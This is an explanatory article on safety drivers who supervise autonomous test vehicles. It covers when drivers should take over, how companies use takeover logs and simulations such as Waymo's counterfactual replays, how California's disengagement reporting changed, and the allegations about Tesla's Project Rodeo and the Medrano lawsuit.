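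response time = 0.64T − 0.33 seconds.

Drivers took about 1.6 seconds to respond when they had three seconds available, and about 2.7 seconds when they had 4.7. They used roughly two thirds of the extra time, so they still had more left over. The worked example therefore simplifies by using a fixed reaction time. A driver who takes two seconds to respond to a gradual drift may respond much faster when the danger is obvious.

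Response times also varied more across the same driver's trials than between drivers. Mole and colleagues attribute about 61% of the variation in their predictions to differences within each driver and 35% to differences between drivers. Their sample was small, but if this holds for safety drivers, a company can't solve the problem simply by hiring people with fast average reactions. Listening for target letters during a trial reduced the time to spare by about 0.1 seconds, which would be 40% of the margin in the worked example.

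### Why simulator times transfer poorly

Takeover times measured in simulators can overestimate or underestimate how long a safety driver needs. Many experiments let participants take their hands off the wheel, so the measured time includes putting them back, whereas a safety driver's hands are already there. But if the clock starts at a request to take over, the measured time excludes noticing the problem and deciding whether to act.

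Participants in experiments also have good reason to expect a failure. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study in which 57 drivers each took over nine times. The request came only 30 to 60 seconds into each session, seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene. A safety driver may supervise for hours without meeting a comparable failure. People may also accept more risk in a simulator because they know they can't be hurt, and simulated movement gives them poorer information about how the car is behaving.

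Researchers often exclude cases in which the driver takes over early, which is the behaviour that matters most here. Liang, Kästle and colleagues excluded 16 of 513 takeovers because the driver either took control before the request or forgot to press a button. Mole and colleagues removed the 2.5% of trials in which the driver acted before the fault. These exclusions are sensible in a study of how people respond to a request or a fault, but taking over before anything has gone wrong is a normal part of a safety driver's job. These experiments can't show whether people do it too often or too seldom.

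### The cost of each error

How often a driver should take over early depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the system will fail, C_F the cost of a needless takeover and C_M the cost of a missed one. A driver who takes over makes a mistake if the system would have coped, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. A driver who waits makes a mistake if it fails, at an expected cost of pC_M. Taking over is the cheaper choice when

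p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

The right-hand side is the takeover threshold. The rule is a simple case of signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people should distinguish a signal from noise when both misses and false alarms have bad consequences.

Suppose that a driver puts the cost of a needless takeover at 1 and the cost of a missed one at 999. The threshold is then 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The company may put the costs at 10 and 990, because a needless takeover also deprives it of data on what the system would have done. Its threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. (These numbers are also invented, and only their ratio matters.)

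If the driver and the company both believe that the chance of failure is 0.5%, they still disagree about what the driver should do. By the driver's figures, taking over has an expected cost of about 1 and waiting about 5, so the driver should take over. By the company's figures, taking over costs about 10 and waiting about 5, so the driver should wait. They would disagree even if the company also put the cost of a missed takeover at 999, because its threshold for taking over would still be a 0.99% chance of failure.

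Because the thresholds are low, most of a careful driver's takeovers will turn out to have been unnecessary. Of every 1,000 takeovers made exactly at the driver's threshold, 999 would be needless. An engineer who looked only at how rarely such takeovers prevented a crash might conclude that the driver was too nervous, even though the driver had followed the rule correctly.

The rule simplifies the real decision. It assumes that a takeover always prevents the crash and never causes one, but a Waymo test driver took over, changed lanes and hit a motorcycle. It also assumes that the driver makes a single choice, although a real driver can keep watching for as long as the time budget allows. Nobody can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk in under two seconds. The threshold describes the balance of costs that a driver's behaviour implies, whether or not the driver calculated it.

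Ordinary drivers seem to judge the car partly by how a person would drive it. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after takeovers and used it to predict how a human would have handled the approach beforehand. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car was closing the gap faster than the model predicted. Adding this comparison to speed and distance improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. Still, a safety driver who judges by the same standard may take over from a system that is safe but brakes later than a person would.

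Drivers may also intervene sooner after experiencing failures. Dixit and colleagues found that the monthly rate of driver-initiated disengagements rose with the rate of system-initiated ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They attribute this to a loss of trust. Losing trust would be rational under the rule, since a driver who has seen more failures should estimate a higher p. But difficult roads or immature software could raise both rates, and the data came only from Google and Mercedes-Benz.

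As the software improves, the rule requires stronger evidence before the driver takes over. Suppose the system fails in one of every 10,000 approaches to an obstacle. To reach a threshold of 0.1%, the driver needs evidence that is about ten times as likely to appear when the system is failing as when it is working. For a threshold of 1%, the evidence has to be about 100 times as likely. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, these figures rise to about 100 and 1,000. The driver then has good reason to wait for stronger evidence, but the car still needs the same distance to stop.

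## What the company learns from a takeover, and what it loses

Engineers learn from a takeover that the driver was worried, but not whether the system was about to fail, because the system stops driving at that point. If the driver waits, the vehicle may record the fault, such as a failure to brake, but the driver then has less time to prevent a collision.

Suppose a company's test cars pass 10,000 parked vans. The drivers take over 100 times, and nothing goes wrong the other 9,900 times. The system's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero, if every takeover was needless, to 1%, if every takeover prevented a crash. If the drivers were more cautious and took over 300 times, the upper figure would rise to 3%, and the company would know less about the same software.

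Engineers use takeover records to find defects, train driving models on human corrections and measure progress. All three are harder because engineers cannot see what would have happened without the takeover.

### From a log to an engineering decision

Suppose a test car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when the door of a van parked 30 metres ahead starts to open into its lane. (The figures are invented.) The log contains the following events.

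| Time after the door starts to move | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The cameras record the door moving, and the system plans to continue at 10 m/s |
| 1.0 s | The driver brakes 20 metres from the door and the system switches off, with its last plan still at 10 m/s |
| 3.0 s | The car stops 10 metres from the door |

The last plan before the takeover would have driven the car into the door. That isn't necessarily a defect, because a system may replace its plan ten times a second and would have made many more before the car got there. An engineer therefore replays the recording without the driver's braking. In the replay, the software registers the door at 1.2 seconds, with 18 metres left, and brakes at 3 m/s². The car needs 16.7 metres to stop, which leaves it just short of the door, so the takeover was unnecessary.

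The engineer could close the case there, but 1.2 seconds is slow to register a door in plain view, so the engineer runs the scene again at 14 m/s (50 km/h). This time the car is 13.2 metres from the door when the software registers it, and even with emergency braking at 6 m/s² the car hits the door at about 22 km/h. The engineer reports a defect in door detection and adds both versions of the scene to the tests for future software. The company may also lower the car's speed beside parked vehicles until a fix passes these tests.

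If the driver had waited until 1.2 seconds, the log would have shown the car starting to brake by itself. But emergency braking had to begin by about 2.2 seconds, so a driver who needs one second to react had to decide by 1.17 seconds, just before the software detected the door.

Many takeovers are not caused by a defect. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) studied 17 Porsche employees who commuted with a system that controlled the car's speed but not its steering. The drivers recorded a spoken reason after each intervention, producing 3,335 annotations over 4,334 km. Most often, they intervened because they wanted the car to drive differently, for instance to take a bend faster. Less often, they intervened because the car had met a situation it wasn't designed for or had used wrong map or sensor information.

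The researchers told these drivers to intervene whenever they liked, so the proportions won't hold for safety drivers. The spoken notes could still be useful in road tests. Earlier researchers tried to infer drivers' reasons from vehicle data alone, which Schwager and colleagues describe as difficult and ambiguous. A spoken explanation takes the driver a few seconds and may save an engineer from looking for a fault that isn't there.

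### Training a model on human corrections

Engineers can also train a driving model to copy what the human did after taking over. The simplest method, direct imitation, reproduces the driver's mistakes. The model learns to brake late if the driver did, and to abandon a reasonable manoeuvre if the driver braked unnecessarily.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to correct for both errors. Ordinary drivers or safety testers supervised the cars, which drove in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A single neural network used camera images and lidar data to propose 32 paths for the next six seconds, and chose one. At each takeover, the car saved the 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after. The researchers removed faulty recordings and kept 11,162 takeovers.

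The method has four steps.

1. **Move the correction earlier.** If a driver began to steer round a pedestrian at a certain moment, the software makes copies in which the steering begins 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds sooner. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now and Δ is the shift, the new path is p(s + Δ) − p(Δ). The subtraction makes the path start where the car is now. The software rejects a copy if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its direction by more than 30 degrees.
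2. **Add alternatives.** The earlier correction may be unsuitable, and some of the shifted paths ran off the drivable area. The software therefore adds the model's own 32 paths and three random variations of each.
3. **Score the candidates.** A second network learns to rank the paths. From normal driving and from human driving after a takeover, it learns to prefer paths close to the one the car actually followed. For the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to mark down the recorded path relative to the alternatives as a group. It does not learn that any particular alternative was right, because no car ever drove it.
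4. **Retrain the model.** The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the example to copy, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if its score is clearly higher. This happened in about a third of cases. The researchers then retrained the part of the driving model that plans and selects paths.

Ren and colleagues tested the new method in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from takeovers not used in training. The original model completed 70.87% of them without a collision or other detected failure. Direct imitation raised this to 75.30%, and the new method to 81.60%. The largest gain was in left turns across oncoming traffic, where success rose from 42.55% to 72.34%. Direct imitation made the model slightly worse than the original when other cars cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle with traffic oncoming. This fits the researchers' argument that copying human corrections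 can teach bad habits.

The retrained model succeeded in about 63 more scenes than the original. This is a substantial gain, but other traffic in the simulation followed its recorded path whatever the test car did, and the paper reports no road test of the retrained model. The scoring step also lowers the score of the path recorded before each takeover, even when the takeover was needless. If drivers are nervous about a harmless manoeuvre, the method may still teach the car to avoid it, although the original plan stays among the candidates.

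*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used takeovers to train a driving model entirely in simulation. The "expert" was a rule-based program with perfect information about the simulated traffic. It took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the model's by more than a set amount. The model first learned to copy the program's actions, then to prefer them to its own. After several rounds of training, the share of 220 test routes that the model completed on time and without violations rose from 25.35% to 40.83%.

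A human driver lacks the perfect information that would make it reasonable to treat every takeover as correct. Ren and colleagues tried a scoring rule inspired by TakeAD that treated the human's recorded path as the better choice. Their model's success rate was 76.31% with that rule and 81.39% with their own rule on the same scenes.

A company has less reason to ask drivers to wait before taking over when it wants the data for training. If a driver takes over early, the company still gets a record of what the model planned and what the driver did instead. Waiting mainly helps engineers learn whether the model's plan would have failed, which they can try to find out afterwards by simulation.

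### How Waymo counted collisions that did not happen

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by Waymo employees, is the most detailed published example. It covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. About 65,000 miles, in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, were driverless. For each disengagement by an operator, Waymo estimated what would have happened if the system had kept driving.

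The simulation starts with the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Engineers give these to the driving software along with the recorded sensor data, and the software drives a simulated car for the next few seconds. Waymo used the software version that was running in the car at the time. A newer version would have had an unfair advantage, since engineers had improved it by studying these same events.

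Waymo then compares the simulated car's path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the paths never overlap, Waymo counts no contact. An overlap doesn't necessarily mean there would have been a collision, because the other people were reacting to what the safety driver did. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the test car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives straight through it.

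Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would respond. The model includes a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving, and Waymo calibrated it with data on real collisions and near-collisions. It has separate versions for lorries, pedestrians and cyclists, among others. If the two paths still overlap, Waymo counts a simulated contact and estimates its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

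Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. In two of the simulated cases, the vehicles did collide on the road, but the collision would have been worse without the takeover. They did not expect any of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight contacts, five of them simulated, were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

Takeovers kept some kinds of collision out of the crash record much more often than others. Of the 15 collisions at an angle, which typically involve a turning or crossing vehicle, 14 occurred only in simulation. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 were real, and in most of these another driver ran into a Waymo car that had stopped or slowed. A safety driver can brake for a car that pulls out, but can do little about one approaching from behind. Anyone who read only the real crash reports would have seen one angled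 collision and might have concluded that the software handled junctions well.

### Where simulation can mislead

The weakest part of the method is its assumptions about how other people behave. Waymo's published results used models that gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary in how they respond. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test car and a car 18 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s, and the test car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². If the modelled driver behind brakes equally hard after 1.0 second, the second car stops with three metres to spare, but if the delay is 1.5 seconds, it hits the test car at about 26 km/h and the company records a collision.

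Simulating the scene with many reaction times would be more informative and would give a probability of collision. Schwall and colleagues mention this option but say they chose single responses for transparency and simplicity. However, Waymo's models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check whether the chosen response was typical.

The assumptions can also make the company's results look worse. In one simulated collision, the Waymo car stopped for a car coming the wrong way down its lane at night, and the other car struck it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or fatigued and would not have reacted. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision.

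Some collisions may go uncounted, because Waymo modelled other people's reactions only where the simulated car overlapped with somebody's recorded path. If a cyclist stopped because the safety driver braked and waved, for example, the recorded cyclist also stops in the replay, where nobody has waved. The paths never cross, so the simulation shows no problem.

The sensor data become less accurate as the replay continues, because the cameras recorded the scene from the real car's position. In the van example, the real and simulated cars are 10 cm apart when the software registers the door and about 1.5 metres apart one second after the takeover. Waymo limited its simulations to a few seconds. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it also used a closed course to check that simulated hard braking matched the real vehicle's. The company considered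 neither simulation nor road driving sufficient on its own to show that a vehicle was ready.

More recent simulators can recreate the scene from the car's new position. The one that Ren and colleagues used turns a recorded drive into a moving three-dimensional model, through a technique called 4D Gaussian splatting, and then generates the camera images and lidar data that the car would have received. This largely addresses the viewpoint problem. However, the other vehicles in that 2026 test followed their recorded paths, so the simulation of human reactions was simpler than Waymo's six years earlier.

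### Miles per disengagement

The simplest measure of progress is the distance driven divided by the number of disengagements. Test cars that cover 10,000 miles with 20 disengagements average 500 miles per disengagement. Over time, a higher figure may well mean better software.

But the company can also raise the figure by changing what its drivers do. If it tells them to wait a little longer before taking over, and they take over 10 times instead of 20, the figure doubles to 1,000 without any change to the software. Moving the cars to easier roads also raises the figure, as does a driver's failure to notice a hazard, provided no crash follows.

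The figure also depends on what counts as a disengagement. Schwall and colleagues counted every time automated driving ended, and found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of cases. Since there were at least 27 simulated contacts, there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, with an average of no more than about 230 miles between them. They say only a tiny fraction were related to safety. A company that reported only those would show far more miles per disengagement for the same driving.

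A company can count real and simulated contacts together instead of counting disengagements. By this measure, Waymo had 47 contacts, or about 7.7 per million miles. If the simulation is accurate, an early takeover doesn't change that rate, because the replay shows what would have happened without it. The company then has no statistical reason to discourage takeovers. But outsiders have to trust the company's simulator, whereas anyone can divide miles by disengagements.

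### California's reporting rule

California used to require companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report disengagements, and people often used these reports to compare companies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has dropped the requirement. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Schwall and colleagues, from a major company, had understood it to cover only certain safety-relevant disengagements. Since the regulator and the company described the same rule so differently, comparisons between companies were probably unreliable.

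Stakeholders told the DMV that disengagement reports were burdensome and included too many routine events with no bearing on safety. Companies benefit from having less to report, but the criticism was sound. The department accepted it and concluded that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights".

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company must now report a takeover if the test driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies no longer have to report purely precautionary takeovers.

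The rules also introduce reports on hard braking, distance travelled and, for driverless operation only, immobilised vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company's reporting duties depend on its type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reported that some of the rules took effect immediately and others were due to follow over several months.

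The change removes much of the incentive to keep takeovers rare, since a cautious driver no longer makes the company look worse. But it again matters that a takeover hides what the car would have done without it. In the van example, the driver braked before the software had registered the door. The replay suggests that the car would have stopped, but it also exposed a weakness that could cause a crash at a higher speed. The company would have to decide whether that was a reportable failure or a precaution. If it never ran the replay, it might honestly report nothing because it didn't know about the weakness.

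The hard-braking reports may encourage earlier takeovers, at least where they apply to vehicles with a test driver. Drivers can usually brake gently if they act early, but if they wait they may have to brake hard, which the company must report.

### Why a company may want early takeovers

A company that wants to see what its system does next also has strong reasons to want the driver to take over early. A collision may injure the driver or somebody outside the car, and the company may have to pay for it. The collision may also put an expensive test vehicle out of use and stop it from collecting data. One driver whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had a manager who told drivers to take over promptly if anything felt wrong, and not to risk the company's property and their own safety by testing the car's limits.

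The company also needs the regulator's permission to test, which is worth far more to it than a few more seconds of data from one parked van. Under California's new rules, it must test with safety drivers, then run driverless tests, and only then apply to run a commercial service, so losing its permit at the first stage would delay both later stages. The DMV can also impose lesser restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions.

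Simulation further reduces the value of those seconds, because engineers can use it to estimate some of what would have happened without an early takeover. It works best when the outcome depends mainly on the car, as with a stationary obstacle on an empty road, and is less reliable when the outcome depends on how a cyclist or another driver would have reacted. The company would learn most from letting the system continue in those cases, but doing so would put the cyclist or driver at risk.

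## What companies ask of drivers, and what drivers do

A company may have good reasons to want drivers to take over early or late, and the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed (labelled P1 to P26) had heard both requests. P23 said his company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive" about taking over, because if they took over as soon as something felt wrong, nobody would find out exactly what the car's abnormal reaction was. P19, whose manager wanted drivers to take over promptly, said they rarely tested the car's limits as a result.

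Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to company strategy. Companies that prioritized efficient testing and good takeover data were more likely to ask drivers to relax their criteria, while companies that prioritized safety were more likely to ask for early takeovers. The paper gives no count for either group and, to protect anonymity, does not name participants' employers. P23 spoke of "my company" and P19 of "my leader", so they may have worked for firms with opposite policies or for two managers at the same firm.

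Asking drivers to be less sensitive isn't necessarily reckless, since they sometimes take over because they dislike the car's style. The Porsche commuters did so when they wanted to take a bend faster, and P23 complained that his car drove very conservatively. Asking drivers to put up with a slow car may reduce safety only a little. But P23's explanation also covered moments when the driver feels that something is wrong.

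"Less sensitive" also gives the driver no number to aim for. A driver who takes over ten times a shift can comply most easily by dropping the takeovers that seemed least likely to be needed. One may involve a traffic cone on an empty road, and another may involve a pedestrian half hidden by a bus. The system may be equally likely to handle both, but a mistake with the pedestrian would do far more harm.

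### In routine driving and in emergencies

When the risk was low, most drivers followed their company's guidance and tightened or relaxed their criteria to match it. P8 regarded this as part of doing the job well. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that in emergencies they ignored the guidance and acted on intuition, because they worried about their own safety, traffic law and being held liable. P12 said it was impossible to think about the company's requirements in a moment of danger. P10 felt relieved and safer holding the wheel.

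Some drivers said they would take over even if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. Certain companies accepted full responsibility for a collision only if the driver had not intervened, so a driver who took over could be held responsible. P16 doubted that a company would keep to that arrangement after an accident. P8 said that fear of liability would not stop them from trying to prevent an accident, but added that colleagues might think differently. Few people would tell an interviewer that they might let a car crash, so these answers are weak evidence of what drivers in general would do.

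An instruction to wait can cause a crash even if every driver ignores it in an emergency, because it affects the driver before the emergency is obvious. In the earlier example of the stationary obstacle, the system is due to brake at 1.5 seconds, and until then the scene looks routine. A driver who needs one second to react has to decide by 1.75 seconds. If the driver waits another half second to see what the car will do before deciding that this is an emergency, braking starts at 3.25 seconds and the car hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. P3 described situations like this, in which it was too late for a takeover to change the outcome.

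The interviews can't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need vehicle logs from similar scenes in which some drivers had instructions to wait and others did not. They could then check whether the first group took over later only in harmless situations or also in dangerous ones.

### Preferring one's own decision

Of the 26 drivers, 21 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the system's decision might be correct. P16 expected to keep doing so even after the system had been right many times: "I would still choose to make it listen to me." Chu and colleagues treat this partly as a human limitation, and ask how people might overcome instinct and overconfidence and hand over control when the system is accurate.

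For a prototype on a public road, P16's attitude is easier to defend than that question implies. If a missed takeover is 999 times as bad as a needless one, the driver should take over whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.1%. A system that decides correctly in 99 of 100 risky situations fails in 1% of them, ten times that threshold. The driver should therefore overrule it, even though the system would usually have been right.

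The calculation assumes that the takeover does no harm, which is less certain in an emergency. Chu and colleagues cite Villemeur's 1992 claim that people who must make a supervisory decision quickly in an unexpected, high-consequence situation will almost certainly get it wrong. This can't be true of every such decision, or safety drivers would do more harm than good. The claim is more plausible for swerving than for braking in a straight line.

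The drivers' preference also reflects how little they could see of the system's plans. Chu and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 study by Trende and colleagues, in which people tended to accept an automated system's suggestion when time was short. Most of the safety drivers said they could not find out quickly and accurately what the car had decided or why. They had to guess the car's plan to compare it with their own, and when the car had been right, they usually learned this only afterward, if at all.

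### Drivers who wait by choice

A driver may also wait to take over without being told to. P24 said that on rare occasions, when the car behaved strangely and no other cars were on the road, they let it continue out of curiosity. P24 said this was wrong and that the system might have recorded it. An empty road reduces the danger to other people, but the vehicle can still hit a barrier, as the TuSimple truck did in Tucson.

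Curiosity can help drivers do this job. Many participants told Chu and colleagues that classroom training did little to help them predict the car, and that they learned its limits by trial and error. P12's company had warned drivers that the radar often missed low objects. P12 found the warning hard to use when an obstacle suddenly appeared, but remembered it well after being startled by one. Drivers who always take over early have fewer chances to learn this way. The company and the driver can therefore both want to see what the car does next, even though the driver faces the physical risk.

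Drivers also take over when there is no danger. Some felt embarrassed when the car made mistakes in front of other road users, and took control to hide its shortcomings. Some broke company rules by taking over because of social pressure or personal preference. Others left the system on and used gestures or mouthed words to show people outside that the car was at fault.

Tesla owners, who have no employer telling them when to intervene, describe similar behaviour. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 users of Autopilot, Tesla's standard driver assistance, and of the beta version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Some switched the system off before it attempted a manoeuvre because they expected it to fail. Others did so because they were embarrassed, because their passengers were uncomfortable, or to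 avoid angering other drivers. After a software update, some used the system briefly to explore its limits, while others stopped using it for a time.

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through online forums and Tesla communities. Of these participants, 91% were male and 30% were engineers, so they were probably more interested in the technology than most owners. The interviews still show that people can be inclined to intervene early, or to wait and watch, without pressure from a company. An employer's instruction adds to whichever inclination the driver already has.

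### The factors side by side

Chu and colleagues summarize these influences in a figure. Their text describes three sets of factors, but the figure has four because it separates the vehicle from its surroundings. The table below gives the figure's contents in slightly simpler wording.

| Set | Factors favouring human control | Factors favouring control by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Responsibility rules that are unfavourable to the driver; strict takeover requirements for safety | Responsibility rules that are friendly to the driver; relaxed takeover requirements for good data |
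| Driver | Feeling responsible for safety; caution; "high-trust" | Feeling responsible for good data; a relaxed attitude; curiosity about the car; "low-trust" |
| Vehicle | Mechanical failure or lost connection; software crash, misidentification or wrong decision | Stable operation; accurate recognition; good decisions |
| Surroundings | Dense traffic; pedestrians nearby; bad weather or road hazards | Few other road users; good driving conditions |

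The two entries about trust are puzzling. Chu and colleagues put "high-trust" on the side of human control but do not say whom or what the driver trusts. If they mean trust in the system, the entry seems to be on the wrong side. A driver who trusts the system should be more willing to leave it on, and in the Swedish test-track experiment, everyone who crashed had high trust in the car.

They may mean drivers' trust in their own judgement. Some participants said they trusted their own decisions more than the machine's, which would fit earlier research, summarised by Nordhoff and De Winter, in which people tend to switch automation off when they are more confident in themselves than in the system. The two labels may also have been swapped by mistake. Either way, the figure is not good evidence that trusting an automated system makes drivers take over sooner.

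The row for the vehicle lists faults that a driver often can't observe directly. A car that has misclassified a pedestrian as a signpost may still look stable and accurate to the driver for another second or two. The driver reacts to signs of a fault, such as late braking or an odd movement of the steering wheel, which may appear well after the fault itself.

The figure also doesn't weight the factors, so it does not show what a driver does when they conflict. For example, a driver may have a relaxed takeover requirement but a pedestrian nearby. Judging by the interviews, the pedestrian would usually matter more once the driver saw a danger, and the company's requirement would have the most influence while the driver was still unsure whether there was one.

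### How companies judge drivers

Companies commonly judged their safety drivers by mileage, working hours and accident rate, according to Chu and colleagues. The accident rate mattered most, and eight participants said an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. P15's company had a zero-tolerance policy and held the safety driver responsible for any accident. P21's company held experienced drivers responsible for accidents by the novices they trained. Two thirds of the participants thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

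Paying or appraising drivers by mileage can discourage takeovers if the company counts only automated distance. For example, if a shift covers 100 km and the driver travels half a kilometre by hand after each takeover, twenty takeovers reduce the counted distance by 10 km, or a tenth. If the company counts every kilometre, a takeover barely changes the total and may even increase it, since a person may drive faster than a cautious test car. Chu and colleagues don't say which method the companies used. Drivers paid or appraised by the hour have no direct reason to delay a takeover or to take over early.

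Judging drivers by accidents probably encourages early takeovers in many situations, but the way blame is assigned can discourage them. P25 said that a driver's responsibility might be reduced if the accident happened in automated mode, provided the driver had not been asleep, distracted or using a phone. Under that rule, an alert driver who sees a collision coming and doubts that it can be avoided is less likely to be blamed if they don't take over. P13 thought a driver might be blamed either way, for contributing to the accident by taking over or for failing to do the job by not taking over. Drivers also had to worry about traffic violations, because Chinese law held them responsible even for those the system had caused.

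Small penalties for needless takeovers can greatly raise a driver's threshold for taking over. The driver with a threshold of 0.1% rates a needless takeover as 1 unit of harm and a missed one as 999. If every needless takeover also leads to an awkward conversation with an engineer, which the driver rates as 9, the total for a needless takeover rises to 10 and the threshold to 10/1,009, or about 1%. To bring the threshold back to 0.1%, the company would have to make a missed takeover ten times as bad for the driver, raising its rating from 999 to 9,990. The company can hardly do that, because a missed takeover may already mean injury or dismissal.

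The accident rate is also a poor measure of one person's work. Waymo's drivers around Phoenix had 18 real contacts in 6.1 million miles, about one per 340,000 miles. At that rate, a driver covering 22,000 miles a year would have one about every 15 years. Among 100 equally careful drivers, six or seven would have a contact in a given year, and the others would look better mostly through luck. A driver who regularly takes over too late could easily keep a perfect record for several years. Other people caused many of Waymo's contacts, and the Chinese participants said they did not have to take responsibility for contacts of that kind. Less mature cars would presumably have more contacts.

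### Project Rodeo

Tesla is the best-known company to face claims that it wants its test drivers to wait before taking over. The claims became public in 2024, when Business Insider reported on a testing group called Project Rodeo. It interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three Autopilot engineers in California, Florida and Texas, most of whom asked to remain anonymous, according to The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*.

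The group was divided into teams with different tasks. The "golden manual" team drove by hand, followed the rules of the road and used no driver assistance. The "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and intervened only to prevent a collision. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* quotes one tester as saying of the work, "you're running on adrenaline the entire eight-hour shift".

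An instruction to intervene only to prevent a collision goes further than P23's instruction to be less sensitive. Under it, the driver may not take over when the car is in the wrong lane, has run a stop sign or is frightening a cyclist, unless a crash is imminent. FSD is also a Level 2 system, so the human is supposed to be driving, and a driver who lets the car go through a stop sign to see what happens is not driving in any ordinary sense.

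The phrase "last possible moment", used in later coverage, can't describe exactly how the testers worked. In the stationary-obstacle example, emergency braking has to start by 2.75 seconds. If it starts 0.2 seconds late, the car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. Reaction times vary, so a driver who aimed for the last moment would be late about half the time and would soon crash.

None of the people interviewed had been in a crash related to FSD, according to The Drive. The testers must therefore have left themselves more room than the phrase implies, at least when a serious collision was possible. This doesn't show that the practice was safe, though, because nine drivers who each covered 22,000 miles a year and had contacts at Waymo's rate would have a better than even chance of getting through a given year without any.

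The accounts are also less systematic than those that Chu and colleagues collected. The testers came forward to journalists, which people with a complaint have more reason to do than people who are content. Still, accounts from nine drivers and three engineers in three states are harder to dismiss than one from a single disgruntled employee. They support the claim that one Tesla team had instructions to intervene late. They provide little information about how other Tesla test drivers work, and the "golden manual" team used no automation, so its drivers had no system to take over from.

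### The Medrano lawsuit

On 27 July 2026, former Tesla manager Javier Medrano filed a lawsuit in a Houston federal court about the company's test fleet in the city. *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados*, an Independent en Español article based on the filing and an interview with him, reports that he filed the complaint himself and alleges that Tesla dismissed him in retaliation for raising safety concerns. He managed operators in the Rodeo team's "critical intervention" group.

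The reports disagree about whether the former Tesla manager's lawsuit claims that Tesla trains operators to wait until the last possible moment to take over so that it can gather data. SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* attributes the claim to the lawsuit, while Independent en Español attributes it to Business Insider. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* states it as fact and links it to the 2024 reporting. The Independent's attribution seems more reliable because its journalists had reviewed the complaint, so it would be unsafe to count the lawsuit as a second, independent source for the practice.

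Medrano mainly alleges that Tesla had too few managers supervising the drivers. He says that in late May 2024, the director of Autopilot told managers in an internal chat that he wanted around one team lead for every 15 drivers. Over the following months, Tesla expanded the Houston team from 15 drivers to 38, working in three shifts around the clock, and left Medrano as the only manager. He says other test cities had several leads.

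In the complaint, Medrano calls the ratio of one to 15 a mandatory safety baseline, but the words quoted from the director's message could equally describe a staffing target. The difference matters legally and morally, because exceeding a safety limit is more serious than falling behind on recruitment. Medrano's work was the same whatever Tesla called the ratio. According to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, he was supposed to audit clips of the driving, go on weekly ride-alongs and manage safety incidents.

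A rough calculation shows how quickly this becomes impossible. Suppose a manager rides with each operator for an hour a week and watches 1% of the driving, and each operator drives for 40 hours. With 15 operators, the rides take 15 hours and the footage six. With 38 operators, the rides take 38 hours and the footage about 15, which makes 53 hours before the manager has dealt with a single incident. (The hours and the 1% are assumptions, and Tesla's actual requirements may have been lighter or heavier.)

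This oversight is particularly important for a team that intervenes late. Operators may not realize they are waiting too long, because most late interventions still succeed. A manager who watches the footage can see how close the car came and tell the operator to act sooner. Medrano alleges that much of this work was not done. If so, Tesla had little way, short of a crash, to notice that an operator in Houston was leaving less and less margin.

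He says he told the director in February 2025 that safety oversight was breaking down and that he was exhausted. The director allegedly replied that his performance rating of 2.5 out of 5 was unacceptable and that another low score would put him on an improvement plan. In late March, he asked for at least a week off and called the request his distress signal.

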